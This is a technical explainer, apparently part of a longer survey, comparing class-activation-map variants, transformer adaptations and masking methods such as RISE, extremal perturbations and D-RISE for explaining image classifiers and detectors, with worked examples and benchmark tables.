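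RSI-Grad-CAM follows the whole path instead. It starts from a black image and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the photograph. At each step, the program multiplies the gradient at every position by the change in activation since the last step. It adds up these products over all steps, and their average over the channel is the channel's weight:

$$w_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial y^c(t)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,dA^k_{ij}(t)$$

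Here $y^c$ is the chosen output and t runs from 0 for the black image to 1 for the photograph. In the small example, the steps up to x = 1 contribute a total of 1 and the later steps contribute nothing, so the method attributes the whole change in output to x.

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) also argues that gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features in a photograph, but its method integrates at a different point. According to Lucas and colleagues, it computes a Grad-CAM map for each partly brightened image, using the difference between that image's channels and those of the black image, and then averages the maps. Both methods need a forward and a backward pass for every step, and the usual recommendation for this kind of integration is 50 to 200 steps.

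Lucas and colleagues show a photograph of guitar picks that VGG-19 classified with a probability of 100 percent. Grad-CAM's map was too faint to see, while RSI-Grad-CAM highlighted the picks. When the network was less certain, the two methods produced similar maps.

The maps are faint for two reasons, both of which a program can partly avoid. The first is small gradients. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the class score before softmax, as Selvaraju and colleagues do, relieves this problem when it arises at the output. It can still arise in intermediate layers. The second reason is that their program adds a small constant to the denominator when it rescales the map, to avoid dividing by zero. A map whose values are all much smaller than that constant looks dark even if its pattern is sound. The examples are therefore good evidence against taking gradients from a saturated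 probability, but weaker evidence against the original Grad-CAM.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM: a weight for every position

However a method averages the gradients, one weight per channel can highlight a place that the model did not use. Suppose a network has a single channel of 2 by 2 positions that responds to leaves, and one fully connected layer with a separate weight for each position. The photograph has a plant in each of the two upper corners:

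$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{weights}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 6, and all of it comes from the plant on the left. Removing the plant's activation on the right would change nothing. The gradients equal the weights, so their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by it:

$$\text{Grad-CAM}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{HiResCAM}=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

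Grad-CAM shows both plants as equally important. XGrad-CAM would put 3 in each of the upper cells, which adds up to the correct score but still assigns half of it to the wrong plant. Averaging can also hide a place that the model used. If the right-hand plant were missing and the weight there were −2, the average gradient would be zero and Grad-CAM's map would be blank, although the score would still be 6.

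HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

$$L^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij}$$

This is the quantity $\phi_j$ that Grad-CAM only approximates. Draelos and Carin prove that, for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, the map reflects the locations the model used. This holds because the class score in such a network is a weighted sum of the activations, plus perhaps a constant. The gradients are the weights of that sum, so the cells of the map add up exactly to the score without the constant.

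HiResCAM's guarantee is useful in practice for fewer networks than it covers. It covers ResNet-50, because pooling followed by one fully connected layer is also a weighted sum. But in ResNet-50, HiResCAM produces the CAM map, and Grad-CAM produces the same map apart from the ReLU and a constant factor. The two methods differ in networks that feed their last channels into a single fully connected layer without pooling, where the guarantee still applies. They also differ in VGG-16, but the guarantee doesn't apply because that network has three fully connected layers.

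The proof also concerns only the cells of the last grid, not the pixels on which a cell's activation depends.

Draelos and Carin also compared the two methods on natural images, partly with the help of crowd workers, and found that Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and rounder. In one photograph, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the model had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, whereas HiResCAM's showed that other parts of the picture had contributed too. In such cases the smoothness of Grad-CAM's map comes from the averaging, even though fuller, smoother maps can look more convincing.

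LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, also weights each position separately but uses only the positive gradients. This suits earlier layers with finer grids, where the gradients within a channel vary a lot. According to Sahar and colleagues, it combines several layers, which gives sharper outlines but may also amplify activations that don't belong to the class. In the last layer of a pooled network, the gradients within each channel are equal, so LayerCAM gives the Grad-CAM+ map and also loses the evidence against the class.

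### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM: weights from running the network again

Score-CAM takes its weights from the network's output. The program stretches one channel to the size of the photograph, rescales it to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the regions where the channel responds stay bright. The network's score for the class on this masked photograph, or the change in that score from a baseline, determines the channel's weight. The program repeats this for every channel and then forms the usual weighted sum.

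For the last layer of ResNet-50, this means 2,048 masked photographs and a full forward pass for each, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass in total. The last layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so it requires 512 passes.

Score-CAM avoids noisy and vanishing gradients, but its weights measure the effect of the pixels under a channel rather than the channel alone, and those pixels also feed all the other channels. Suppose a channel responds to collars and the classifier gives it a weight of zero. If its stretched grid uncovers the cat's face, the masked photograph gets a high score for "tiger cat", so the collar channel gets a high Score-CAM weight. Sahar and colleagues similarly mention that Score-CAM may emphasise regions with high activations that are irrelevant to the class.

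Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy introduced in 2020, tests the channel itself. The program sets all activations in one channel to zero, recomputes the class score and uses the drop, relative to the original score, as the channel's weight. It also needs one run per channel, but each run can start at the chosen layer. At the last layer of ResNet-50, only pooling and the final layer remain, so 2,048 runs cost very little. At an earlier layer, or in VGG-16 with its large fully connected layers, they cost more. (These separate drops are a form of access to single channels, but the finished map adds them together like any other weights.)

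In a pooled network no run is necessary, because removing a channel lowers the class score by exactly its weight times its mean. In the three-channel example the drops are 1, 1 and −0.75, so the map before the ReLU, up to a constant factor, is:

$$1\cdot A^1+1\cdot A^2-0.75\cdot A^3=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\2&-0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The CAM map had values of 5, 1, 1 and −2, and their mean was the class score. In this map, the bottom right cell looks almost neutral, although it subtracted from the score. The drop in score already reflects the size of the channel's activations, so multiplying by the activations again counts them twice. This favors channels that respond strongly over a large area. RSI-Grad-CAM also counts activations twice. In a pooled network, it would give the same weights, apart from a constant factor, if a black image left all channels at zero.

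### Eigen-CAM and Opti-CAM

Eigen-CAM finds the single set of channel weights that captures as much as possible of the activity at all grid positions, known as the first principal component. The map is the sum of the channels with these weights. Eigen-CAM uses no gradients, so it needs only one forward pass. It doesn't use the class either, so the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are identical.

Sahar and colleagues found that Eigen-CAM still did well on some measures. On flower photographs, with ResNet-50, it had the smallest average drop of the six established methods, 31.3 percent against 33.0 for Grad-CAM. They explain that Eigen-CAM highlights the dominant flower whatever the target class, which keeps enough of the evidence for the prediction. So a method can get a good average drop on photographs with one main object even if its heatmap doesn't depend on the class it is supposed to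 explain.

Opti-CAM searches for a separate set of channel weights for each photograph. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, describe it as a combination of CAM and masking methods that optimises each map with a standard numerical procedure. Opti-CAM tries a set of weights, masks the photograph with the resulting map, and adjusts the weights to raise the class score of the masked photograph. Each adjustment takes another forward and backward pass. Because the map is optimised this way, it should do well in tests that also use it to mask the photograph, so a good average drop is weaker evidence for Opti-CAM than for a method that did not optimise anything similar.

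### ADAPT-CAM: fewer channels, chosen for each photograph

ADAPT-CAM, the method that Sahar and colleagues propose, shows how elaborate the weights had become by 2026. Its starting point is that a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of channels includes many weak ones, which can add noise to the map. Earlier methods either keep all of them or use fixed settings for every photograph. ADAPT-CAM computes its settings anew each time:

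1. Compute the gradients of the class probability and, with one extra backward pass, how quickly they change as the activations change. Each channel gets a factor between 0 and 1, which is low if its gradients change quickly compared with their size. Such gradients are a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.
2. Compute the local contrast at each position, which is the distance between an activation and the mean of the cells around it, divided by their standard deviation. The size of this neighbourhood depends on how widely the important activations are spread over the photograph.
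3. At each position, multiply the channel's factor, the positive part of the gradient and the local contrast. The sum of these products over the channel is its importance.
4. Sort the channels by importance and add them up from the top. The running total rises steeply and then flattens. The rank at which it bends is called the knee, K.
5. Multiply the importance of the channel at rank r by $e^{-(r-1)/K}$, use the results as weights for the original channels, and smooth the finished map slightly.

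The last factor is 1 for the top channel and falls to 0.37 K places further down, so weak channels fade out gradually. Over 200 photographs, the average knee was at rank 219 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and at rank 58 of 1,024 in DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.

A channel's importance depends on what happens at each position, but step 5 condenses it into one weight. ADAPT-CAM can therefore make the same averaging error as Grad-CAM, and would also highlight both plants in the example. It discards the negative gradients too.

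Sahar and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs per network. Besides the average drop, they report insertion and deletion scores, which measure how the class probability changes as a program reveals or removes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them. The table compares ADAPT-CAM with the best of the other methods. DINOv2 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, and Attention Rollout traces a transformer's attention weights through its layers.

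| Network | Average drop: ADAPT-CAM | Average drop: best other | Insertion: ADAPT-CAM | Insertion: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 16.8% | 38.9% (Grad-CAM++) | 0.582 | 0.578 (Grad-CAM++) |
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 41.2% (Grad-CAM++) | 0.530 | 0.523 (Score-CAM) |
| DINOv2 | 7.3% | 8.8% (Attention Rollout) | 0.875 | 0.840 (Attention Rollout) |
| ViT-B/16 | 19.2% | 20.2% (RISE) | 0.754 | 0.734 (RISE) |

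(A lower average drop and a higher insertion score are better.)

On the two convolutional networks, the insertion scores differ by less than their standard errors of about 0.012. ADAPT-CAM has a large lead in the average drop and in how often the darkened photographs raise the network's confidence. They do so in 34.6 percent of cases against 18.6 for Grad-CAM++ on DenseNet-121, and in 25.8 percent against 12.8 for Score-CAM on ResNet-50. Both measures come from darkening the photographs, which tends to favour maps that leave more visible, and only comparing maps of equal area would rule this out as a cause. On the transformers, the clearest lead is in the deletion score, where lower is better. ADAPT-CAM scores 0.104 against 0.315 for RISE on DINOv2, and 0.352 against 0.484 on ViT-B/16.

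Sahar and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing or changing them one at a time, using DenseNet-121 and 250 photographs. Without channel selection, the average drop rose from 10.9 to 16.2 percent, and with a hard cutoff at the knee it rose to 13.2 percent. This supports selecting channels gradually. But the complete method's insertion score was 0.674 in this test and 0.582 in the main one, on the same network. Chance doesn't easily explain so large a gap, so the photographs or settings probably differed. The variants can still be compared with one another, but not with the methods in the main test.

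### Vision transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer has no channels in the usual sense. It cuts the photograph into a grid of patches (14 by 14 in ViT-B/16) and represents each patch by a list of 768 numbers, called a token. In each layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens. An additional class token, which belongs to no patch, collects information about the whole image.

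Sahar and colleagues adapt the CAM family by leaving out the class token and arranging the remaining tokens in their original 14 by 14 grid. The first number of every token forms the first channel, the second number forms the second, and so on up to 768. The formulas then work as before, but three things change.

The standard ViT-B/16 computes its class scores from the class token alone, so the last layer's output patch tokens don't affect the scores and their gradients are zero. Getting nonzero gradients requires using the tokens from before the last attention step, or a version of the network that averages the patch tokens. Sahar and colleagues write that they take the tokens from the output of the last layer, so it is unclear how they obtained usable gradients for ViT-B/16.

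Token values can also be negative, because no ReLU precedes them. A negative activation with a negative gradient raises the class score, at least in the linear approximation. Methods that drop negative gradients therefore discard this evidence for the class, while in a convolutional network they discard only evidence against it. This may be one reason Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 in the same comparison, with an average drop of 41.8 percent against 30.7 percent, although it did better on both convolutional networks.

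Attention can move information between any two patches, so a token deep in the network may carry evidence from elsewhere in the photograph. Convolutional networks with large receptive fields have the same problem, but a transformer can mix distant patches from its first layer.

Vision-language models also require a heatmap method to explain an output other than a class score. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, and gradient methods can start from that score. Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method designed for CLIP. A multimodal language model such as LLaVA writes an answer to a question about a picture, so the user has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment.

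Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that, when a model answers from both a picture and text, gradients through its image part do not reliably show what influenced the answer, because the answer depends on how the picture interacts with the text. They therefore hide regions of the picture and search for a small set that supports the answer. A simple version of this search adds one region at a time, trying every remaining region at each step, which takes 2,080 runs of the model for 64 regions. A CAM-style map would take far less computation, but the interaction with the text is a plausible reason to distrust it here.

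### The methods compared

The costs are for one map at the last layer of ResNet-50, with its 2,048 channels.

| Method | Source of the weights | Cost | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, weighted by α | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | Small patterns that fade, in theory | Close to Grad-CAM+; unstable α; no evidence against the class |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients averaged by activation | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | Influence of empty positions | One weight per channel |
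| RSI-Grad-CAM | Gradients summed from a black image to the photograph | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | Vanishing gradients | Counts activations twice; choice of starting image |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each position | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | Averaging error | Guarantee only with one final fully connected layer |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at each position | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | Averaging error; coarse grid, with earlier layers | No evidence against the class |
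| Score-CAM | Score of the photograph masked by the channel | About 2,048 full forward passes | Dependence on gradients | Tests pixels, not the channel |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score without the channel | 1 forward pass, 2,048 short runs | Dependence on gradients | Counts activations twice |
| Eigen-CAM | First principal component | 1 forward pass | Dependence on gradients | Same map for every class |
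| Opti-CAM | Search for each photograph | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per adjustment | Fixed formula for the weights | Optimises something close to what tests measure |
| ADAPT-CAM | Positive gradients, their rate of change and local contrast | 1 forward, 2 backward passes | Noise from weak channels | One weight per channel; no evidence against the class |

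## How does RISE build a heatmap without looking inside the model?

RISE hides random parts of a photograph, runs the network on each version and records the probability of the chosen class. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the average probability over the versions in which that pixel was visible. An older method works the same way but hides only one patch at a time.

### Covering one patch at a time

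Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether a classifier recognises the object itself or only its surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and making a heatmap from the resulting changes in probability. Other researchers later filled the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

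One of the test photographs showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". The procedure works for any number the network computes, including the total activity of a single channel, which Zeiler and Fergus also recorded.

The number of network runs depends on the step width. A 64 by 64 pixel patch that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 21 positions in each direction on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so one heatmap takes 441 runs.

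Occlusion can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the network would recognise the class from either one. Covering one dog leaves the other visible, so the probability hardly changes, and the map highlights neither. A larger patch helps only if it can cover both dogs.

### Averaging over random masks

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks that each hide many regions at once. Some masks cover both dogs, some cover one and some cover neither.

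Let I be the photograph and M a random mask with the value 1 at pixels that stay visible and 0 at pixels that turn black. Multiplying the two gives the masked photograph I ⊙ M, and f is the probability the network returns for the chosen class. The importance of a pixel λ is the expected value of f, given that λ is visible:

$$R(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

To compute this, one needs the probability of each particular mask m, given that λ is visible. It is zero if m hides λ. Otherwise it is the mask's ordinary probability divided by the probability that λ is visible. Since m(λ) is either 0 or 1, it can serve as a factor that covers both cases:

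$$R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]}\sum_m f(I\odot m)\;m(\lambda)\;P[M=m]$$

The heatmap is therefore a sum of masks, each weighted by the output it produced. Grad-CAM's map is also a weighted sum, but of channels. RISE's masks are random, so they contain no information about any channel.

The sum has far too many terms to compute. Even a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each visible or hidden, allows 2⁴⁹ masks, or about 563 trillion. RISE uses a Monte Carlo estimate instead, which means that it draws N masks at random and averages over those:

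$$R(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\cdot\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

If each pixel is visible half the time, the divisor is N/2, about the number of masks that left the pixel visible. With a limited number of masks, the estimate also contains sampling noise.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 had also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, while the map for "cow" highlighted a black one. The researchers suggest that the network mistook the black sheep for a cow because its training data contained few black sheep. The "cow" map supports the claim that the network made this mistake, but it can't show why.

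RISE also works on captioning models, where f is the probability of the next word given the photograph and the words so far. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", one set of masked photographs is enough to draw separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

### How RISE makes its masks

Hiding each pixel independently would scatter black dots over the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against this. Small changes to individual pixels can alter a network's output in ways that have little to do with the content of the picture, and the larger the number of possible masks, the more samples a good estimate needs. They therefore start from a coarse grid. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the steps are:

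1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Stretch the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, so that each cell is about 32 pixels wide and the edges between visible and hidden areas are gradual.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position. The stretched grid is one cell larger than the photograph in each direction, which leaves room to shift the piece by up to 32 pixels.

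After the second step, a mask also has values between 0 and 1, which dim pixels. The exact definition of R covers only masks of zeros and ones, but in the estimate a pixel at half brightness counts half.

Each cell is as wide as the block of pixels that corresponds to one position in ResNet-50's last grid, so the regions RISE hides are no finer than those Grad-CAM's map distinguishes there. But the random shifts move the cells' edges from mask to mask, which avoids a fixed pattern of squares in the result.

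Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They acknowledge that this makes RISE computationally heavy and that some maps are still noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes. Each run returns the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, so once the runs are done, a map for another class takes only another weighted sum of the same masks.

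### "Either" and "both" can look the same

Averaging over combinations lets RISE find redundant evidence, but the average doesn't show how the pieces of evidence combine. Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, each visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. C is irrelevant, and the output is 1 if the network recognises the object and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | Output if either region suffices | Output if both are needed |
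|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 1 | 1 |
| Visible | Hidden | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | Visible | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 | 0 |

RISE's value for A is the average of the two rows in which A is visible. That is 1.00 if either region suffices and 0.50 if both are needed, and B has the same values. Hiding C does not change the score, so C's value is the average of all four rows, which is 0.75 in the "either" case and 0.25 in the "both" case.

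A and B therefore exceed the background by 0.25 in both cases. Rescaling each map to values between 0 and 1 sets A and B to 1 and C to 0, so the two maps are identical. But hiding A alone would leave the output at 1 in one case and reduce it to 0 in the other.

The values before rescaling differ, so a user who keeps them has a clue to whether either region suffices or both are needed. A second run with a different share of visible cells gives another clue. If each region is visible with probability p, A exceeds the background by (1 − p)² when either region suffices and by p(1 − p) when both are needed. With p at 0.8, these differences are 0.04 and 0.16. The comparison would be harder to interpret in real photographs, where the output is rarely just 0 or 1 and many regions interact.

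The Shapley value also gives A and B 0.5 each in both cases. One number per region is not enough to describe how two regions work together.

The contrast also shrinks as more regions affect the output. A region that alone decides the output exceeds the background by 0.5. If a picture shows five sheep and any one suffices, each sheep exceeds the background by only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The contrast is the same for five parts that must all be visible. Rescaling makes these regions bright again, but it amplifies the sampling noise by the same factor.

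RISE preserves evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM's ReLU removes. Suppose the network returns 1 only if A is visible and a misleading region D is hidden. The values are 0.50 for A, 0.25 for an irrelevant region and 0 for D. After rescaling, irrelevant regions have a value of 0.5 and appear in a medium colour, while D appears in the darkest. A reader who takes the medium colour for moderate importance would misread most of the map.

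### Searching for one mask

A program can also search for a single mask with a large effect instead of averaging over thousands of masks. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes two versions of this search. In the deletion game, the program looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability drop sharply. In the preservation game, it looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the probability high.

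The two games answer the question that RISE's rescaled map leaves open. The table applies each method to the example above.

| Method | Either region suffices | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: drop in output when it hides one region | 0 | 1 |
| RISE: A or B minus background | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Deletion game: smallest region to hide | A and B together | A or B alone |
| Preservation game: smallest region to keep | A or B alone | A and B together |

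When either region is enough on its own, the search returns only A or B and doesn't show that the other would also have worked. One mask from one game can therefore leave out half of the evidence, and seeing how the regions combine requires both games.

In the deletion game, a mask m has a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept) at each pixel u. The basic objective is:

$$\min_m\;\lambda\sum_u\big(1-m(u)\big)+f_c\big(\Phi(I;m)\big)$$

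Φ(I; m) is the photograph after deletion and $f_c$ is the probability of class c. The first term grows with the deleted area, the second falls as the deletion lowers that probability, and λ sets their relative weight. The program uses the gradient of this sum to improve the mask step by step.

Deleting a region requires putting something in its place. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and a strong blur, and mostly used blur because it creates fewer sharp edges. But the search for a mask could succeed without removing the object. In one photograph, the mask formed delicate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artificial patterns to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. These changes misled the network without revealing what it normally relies on.

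They made three changes to prevent such solutions:

- The program optimises a mask of only 28 by 28 values, which it then enlarges and blurs, so that the mask can't contain fine patterns.
- A penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring mask values differ, favours simple shapes with few edges.
- The program shifts the photograph by a few random pixels at each step, so that the mask has to work for slightly different alignments.

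The search takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. That is far fewer runs than RISE needs, but the search requires gradients. So although Fong and Vedaldi call their approach model-agnostic, it doesn't work when only the model's outputs are available.

To check that the masks did not merely exploit the blur, they simplified the masks for 5,000 photographs into hard-edged regions and filled these with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three fills, which is good evidence that the masks had found relevant regions.

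Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to form guesses they could test. In a picture of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon, not the jar of sauce. They then blurred each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more. In the training pictures they looked at, chocolate sauce seemed to appear with spoons more often than with jars, which may explain the result. In a picture of a truck, an older method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

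### Fixing the area first

The balance between area, smoothness and effect has no natural unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that other settings of the penalties produce other masks, and that there is no clear way to compare them. They therefore fix the area in advance. For a chosen share a of the photograph, the program searches only for the mask with the strongest effect:

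$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\text{area}(m)=a}\Phi(m\otimes I)$$

Here Φ is the class score before softmax, m ⊗ I is the photograph with everything outside the mask blurred, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. The program repeats the search for several mask areas. The extremal perturbation is the mask found for the smallest area that reaches a required score, usually the score of the whole photograph.

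The program enforces the area by sorting the mask's values and comparing them with a list that contains the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. Any difference adds a large penalty. It keeps the mask smooth by spreading each value over its neighbourhood and taking the maximum at each pixel. An ordinary blur would take the average, which would pull small regions below 1, so the network would receive them only partly sharp.

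In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15 percent of the area scored higher than the whole picture. In the deletion test, blurring the best 20 percent lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. So one compact region of this photograph was both sufficient and necessary, at least when the rest was blurred.

Fong and colleagues take an extremal mask to show that no smaller mask would reach the required score. That follows only if each search finds the best possible mask. A gradient search can stop at a mask that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The program also tries only six areas between 5 and 80 percent, so the smallest area that reaches the score may lie between two of them.

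They also report that in 98.45 percent of ImageNet validation photographs, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to the extremal area. They conclude that networks usually add up evidence steadily. With the six standard areas, though, a photograph whose extremal area is 10 percent has only one smaller mask, which leaves nothing to compare. Such cases may partly explain the high percentage.

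Each search takes 1,600 steps, so six areas need 9,600 forward and backward passes, more computation than RISE's 8,000 forward passes. With this extra computation, the method did slightly better than RISE in the pointing game.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
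| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |

(VOC and COCO are collections of photographs with annotated objects.)

Grad-CAM was best in three of the four comparisons, with a tiny fraction of the computation. But the pointing game measures localisation, and an extremal mask may correctly leave out most of an object if a small part of it is sufficient. The masks also have no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues had to add up masks of several sizes and blur the sum before they could take part.

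### D-RISE: explaining a box

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. It proposes many boxes at once, and the proposals change when somebody masks the picture, so there is no single probability that RISE could use to weight a mask. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with D-RISE, which measures how well the detector can still produce the original detection. For each proposal on the masked picture, the program multiplies three numbers:

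- the overlap between the proposed box and the original one, as a share of the area that the two boxes cover together,
- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions,
- the detector's own estimate that the proposed box contains an object, if it provides one.

The mask's weight is the highest product of overlap, class similarity and object estimate among all proposals. If the best proposal has an overlap of 0.8 with the original box, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object estimate of 0.95, the mask's weight is 0.68. If another mask shifts the box and reduces the overlap to 0.3, the weight drops to 0.26, even though the detector still assigns the right class. The map therefore reflects both the label and the position of the box.

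D-RISE normally uses 5,000 masks with grids of 16 by 16 cells. On one V100 graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per picture with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. These times cover all the boxes in a picture because, as in RISE, the same runs are used for every heatmap.

The maps showed that detectors also use evidence outside the box, such as a tap to detect a sink or ski poles to detect skis. The user can specify any box and label, and so can also apply D-RISE to an object the detector missed. For an undetected backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had responded to them but lost the detection at a later step.

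To test D-RISE, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv3 on pictures in which they had put a coloured dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they later moved the dot to an empty part of a picture, YOLOv3 sometimes detected a hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. This is stronger evidence than a plausible map on an ordinary picture, because the researchers had built in the shortcut and so knew what the map should highlight.

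In the pointing game with boxes, D-RISE scored 96.6 percent and Grad-CAM 52.3 percent. Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage because it explained only a class probability. In YOLOv3, this means its map comes from a single channel that holds information on many detections, so it highlights all objects of a similar kind. The result shows that Grad-CAM needs adapting before it can explain a particular box, but it is weak evidence of how the two methods compare on classifiers.

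### Finer grids and other shapes

A finer grid should give a more detailed heatmap, but it also makes each mask less likely to show the whole of an important feature. Suppose a dog's face covers 2 by 2 cells, and each cell has an even chance of being visible. On average, one mask in 16 shows the whole face. If the cells are half as wide and half as tall, the face covers 16 cells and only one mask in 65,536 shows all of it, so a set of 8,000 masks probably contains none. The network may still recognise a partly hidden face, but its output then varies with many small details of the mask, and the average takes more masks to settle.

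Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side produced stable but coarse maps, while grids with more than 12 produced noisy ones unless the program used over 10,000 masks. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues also found more speckles in their maps when they refined the grid to 30 by 30 cells.

Sakowicz's own method, VRISE, keeps large cells but changes their shape. It scatters random points over the photograph and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the photograph into a mesh of irregular polygons called a Voronoi mesh. VRISE uses many different meshes, so the edges fall in different places, and irregular cells may fit an object's outline better than squares do.

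VRISE also rejects masks that hide everything or nothing, because they don't help locate the evidence. Such masks practically never occur with RISE's usual settings, but on a 4 by 4 grid with a tenth of the cells visible on average, 19 percent of the masks would hide everything.

On ImageNet photographs, Sakowicz found that VRISE did modestly but consistently better than RISE in tests that add or remove pixels in order of their heatmap values. The improvement was larger for pictures with several objects of the same class. In the pointing game, VRISE did better than RISE only with large cells, where irregular shapes should help most.

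LIME, which is older than RISE, divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides them in random combinations and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The patches follow visible outlines, so the map can look precise, but Petsiuk and colleagues argue that the patches may not match the regions the network uses. The map also can't show when only half of a superpixel matters.

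GLAS, another method that Sakowicz describes, masks the picture with soft round spots on a grid. One version removes the most important area and then repeats the process. This suits pictures with several objects of one class, where the most prominent object can otherwise dominate the map.

### Search without gradients

Like RISE, the newest masking methods need only the model's outputs, but they search for a small region instead of averaging. According to Gu and colleagues, LIMA introduced the greedy version of this search in 2024, which adds one region at a time. Other methods extended the search to object detectors in 2025 and to the answers of multimodal language models in 2026.

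Greedy search fails on evidence that works only in combination. In the example where A and B are both needed, adding A alone leaves the output at 0, and so does adding B or C. The first step is therefore a guess. Gu and colleagues propose two ways around this:

- CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, tests the groups singly and the best ones in pairs, and hands the winning group or pair to an ordinary search as its starting point.
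- TRACE looks for the best set of exactly k regions. It draws random sets, keeps those with the highest outputs, raises the probability of drawing the regions they contain, and repeats this for several rounds.

TRACE begins like RISE, with random masks weighted equally. RISE keeps drawing from the same distribution, so many of its runs use masks that reveal little. TRACE concentrates later runs on promising combinations. However, the user has to choose k in advance, and applying TRACE twice can produce different sets.

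Other work aims to reduce the computation that the search needs. PhaseWin is faster than greedy search because its computation grows in proportion to the number of image regions, while that of greedy search grows with the square of that number. Gu and colleagues compared the two searches on photographs divided into about 64 regions.

| Search | CLIP RN101: runs | CLIP RN101: insertion | ResNet-101: runs | ResNet-101: insertion |
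|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4,080 | 0.668 | 4,080 | 0.841 |
| PhaseWin | 1,790 | 0.569 | 1,750 | 0.804 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 1,670 | 0.669 | 1,490 | 0.815 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 3,390 | 0.704 | 3,650 | 0.839 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 3,580 | 0.685 | 3,730 | 0.848 |

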